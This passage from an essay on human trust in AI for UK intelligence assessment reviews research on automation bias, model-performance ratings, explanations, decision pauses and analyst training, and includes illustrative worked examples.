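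Hughes and colleagues proposed more specific measures in 2024. Developers would supply model cards, which are standard records of a model's training data, intended use and limitations. Language models would cite their sources accurately so that analysts could check them. Hughes and colleagues also mention LIME and SHAP, two methods for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output.

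For officials, they recommended a layered approach in which anyone could understand the final assessment and readers with more expertise could ask for technical detail, perhaps in an annex. One interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill or interpretation from its reader. Hughes and colleagues were less sure that this standard could still be met as AI is used more widely. They pointed to evidence at the Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson had struggled with key terms, statistics and charts as prime minister.

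More detail can also mislead. Another interviewee warned that officials who read a lot about a particular tool might give it too much weight and discard other sources. Most participants thought telling officials that AI had played a part would usually be enough, because the analyst remains responsible for weighing the model's limits. Hughes and colleagues wanted the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who leads on standards for UK analysts, to issue guidance on when to mention AI and in what words.

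### Reducing a model to one rating

Under the 2024 scheme, analysts would start with several measures of a model's performance, which might include its error rate, precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant items that it flags), along with information about where the model and its training data came from. They would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose the standard wording for how likely a judgement is and how confident they are in it.

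This would suit officials with little time, and it resembles how analysts already summarise doubts about human sources. But overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a particular output is right.

Suppose a program sorts 10,000 items, of which 100 are relevant. It flags 95 per cent of the relevant items and 5 per cent of the rest, which makes 95 correct flags and 495 false ones. It has sorted 9,500 items correctly, so its accuracy is 95 per cent, although a program that flagged nothing would be 99 per cent accurate. Only 95 of its 590 flags are right, or 16 per cent. An analyst who based the final wording on the 95 per cent figure would call a flagged item almost certainly relevant when it probably wasn't.

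Historic consistency doesn't solve this. The program could score 95 per cent every month for years, but the share of its flags that are correct would still depend heavily on how common relevant items are, as the table shows for the same program.

| Relevant items in 10,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 518 | 4% | 95% |
| 100 | 590 | 16% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% | 95% |

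One rating also cannot describe both the items the program flags and those it leaves out. If 100 items are relevant, about one in six flagged items is relevant, compared with only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged items, though those five might include the most important one.

Hughes and colleagues do not define "accuracy" in their scheme, and their analysts would have the precision figure before losing it in the simplified rating. The scheme would work better if the rating described the kind of output used in the assessment, for instance by saying that about one in six such flags has proved correct. Even then, analysts would have to revise the figure whenever they used the program on different material, often without knowing how much of that material was relevant.

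The same problem affects accreditation, another of the 2024 recommendations. Hughes and colleagues wanted a formal programme to check that AI systems meet minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency, with a record of known biases. Each organisation would then approve a system for a specific problem. This local approval matters more for calibrated trust, because a system that passed the central tests could produce flags that were right 4 per cent of the time in one office and 68 per cent in another.

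### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and how confident it was.

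Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, it highlighted the words or sentences that LIME or one of the researchers had picked as best supporting the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences.

On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw a LIME explanation of the AI's answer were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

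These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, seeing an explanation of the AI's answer made people more willing to agree with it, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious, so participants learned to rely on it less.

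None of these explanations required any mathematics, so making explanations easier to read, as the 2022 team wanted, may not be enough. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw one version of the researcher-written explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the people who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate. An agency that asked its analysts whether they liked a tool's explanations could easily conclude that the explanations worked.

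Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they still had to work out the answer for themselves.

The participants were not experts, and they typically spent about 17 seconds on a review. An analyst with more knowledge and time might make better use of an explanation. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) suggests that explanations could directly affect decisions when people have enough time to review them. However, analysts rarely have that much time during triage.

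Source citations may be more useful than the kinds of explanation Bansal and colleagues tested, such as highlighting the words that influenced the model, because they lead the analyst to evidence he or she can judge separately. But the analyst has to open the source, and a neat list of references could reassure someone who checks none of them.

### Making people think first

One of the 2024 interviewees wanted assessment bodies to put "meaningful bumps in the road" so that people would stop and question a machine's output. Hughes and colleagues discuss this as part of a culture of challenge, but designers can also build such pauses into software.

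Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In some versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In three others, participants first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The table combines these three versions, whose results did not differ significantly from one another.

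| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Holding back the suggestion more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people without AI did much better on those questions, and participants still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions.

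The overall score barely changed. The averages imply that correct choices fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain. The invented analyst B faced the same trade-off, and here too, whether it is worthwhile depends on which errors matter most.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An agency that used satisfaction surveys to decide which tools to keep would probably drop those designs. Participants who trusted the AI more were also more likely to choose the wrong ingredient on its advice, but not significantly more likely to follow it when it was right. The designs' benefits were greater for people who enjoy mental effort, which may be encouraging for intelligence work, since it presumably attracts such people.

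Bumps also take time. A 30-second wait for each of the 590 flags in the earlier example would add almost five hours, so it would make sense to reserve bumps for outputs with serious consequences. They would not catch relevant messages that the program failed to flag.

### Training that builds trust

Hughes and colleagues wanted analysts to learn how to question models, interpret their outputs and challenge them, and to find out what AI was good for by practising in simulations. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy would first work out who needed what training. Officials and their staff would receive basic briefings on AI and on how agencies check it. Before high-stakes decisions, they could also attend a short expert briefing, with help from the government's network of chief scientific advisers. Hughes and colleagues thought these sessions might eventually become unnecessary.

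A course could build officials' trust, as the 2024 recommendation intends, without making them better at recognising mistakes. Suppose an official starts like analyst B, accepting 75 per cent of right outputs and rejecting 50 per cent of wrong ones. After a course that presents the system's successes, the official accepts more outputs, both right and wrong. Another course shows where the system tends to fail. The invented results below are for 100 yes/no questions.

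| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Score if system is 80% accurate | Score if system is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 50% | 70 | 65 |
| After a course on its successes | 90% | 20% | 76 | 62 |
| After a course on its failures | 90% | 60% | 84 | 78 |

Building trust helps this official with the better system, so the 2024 recommendation could help if officials are too cautious. With the worse system, the same course lowers the score. An organisation could tell the two kinds of training apart by testing people before and after the course on outputs with known answers, and counting separately how many correct and incorrect outputs they accept. A questionnaire about confidence would show an improvement in both cases.

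A short briefing could also make people more prone to over-rely on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among people with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

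An introductory briefing might therefore make an official who knew nothing about AI more likely to over-rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn did not test this, since they compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone. They also found that describing an adviser, human or AI, as more or less competent affected people's decisions. A certificate of accreditation might have a similar effect, whether or not the system suited the job.

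More substantial training may work better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn about AI and human-machine teaming. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They also did the task in May 2025, about two years after the public did, and many more people had used chatbots by then.

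*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a randomised trial of doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), describes the doctors' training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their outputs. Hughes and colleagues wanted similar training for analysts.

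According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, 44 doctors completed 20 hours of this training and then diagnosed six cases. Half received correct suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but AI-Rx reports that they still anchored on it and concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. The trial suggests that 20 hours of training is not enough to eliminate the bias, but it cannot show whether the training reduced it, because every doctor had been trained.

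Ellison sees a pressing case for giving all-source analysts AI-literacy training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models may help doctors more when they come with such training. But doctors could benefit more on average just by accepting more good advice, so a larger benefit would not show that trained people catch more errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching people about their biases. If that also holds for analysts, a course in critical thinking would be a poor substitute for software that makes them pause before deciding.

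### Experience with the subject and the system

Expertise in a subject gives some protection against misplaced trust, but it may take a long time to acquire. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which moderately experienced radiologists were right 24.8 per cent of the time when the supposed AI was wrong, only five percentage points better than inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did much better, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy sharply.

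Trained military crews have trusted automation both too little and too much. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to three deaths. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made those accidents more likely. Training individual operators would do little to change such a practice unless their commanders changed it too.

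Hughes and colleagues also hoped that analysts would learn a particular model's strengths through trial and error and from its track record. Analysts can do this only if they find out which outputs were right. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they were correct, but an analyst may wait months to find out or never find out.

Simulations can fill this gap because the organisers know the answers. They should include cases where the model fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A demonstration in which the model always works would therefore prepare analysts badly for using it. But research on algorithm aversion suggests that too many failures could put analysts off a good system.

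Realistic proportions would avoid both problems but make practice slow. If a system is wrong once in 100 outputs, an analyst would have to work through about 1,000 to see ten mistakes. Organisers could include extra failures to save time, provided they told analysts the real rate.

What analysts learn from the simulation can also go out of date. The National Academies committee warned that people will struggle to keep an accurate picture of an AI system that learns and changes, and that time for training may be limited. If an agency replaced its model, it would need to run the simulation again, because analysts might otherwise keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's.
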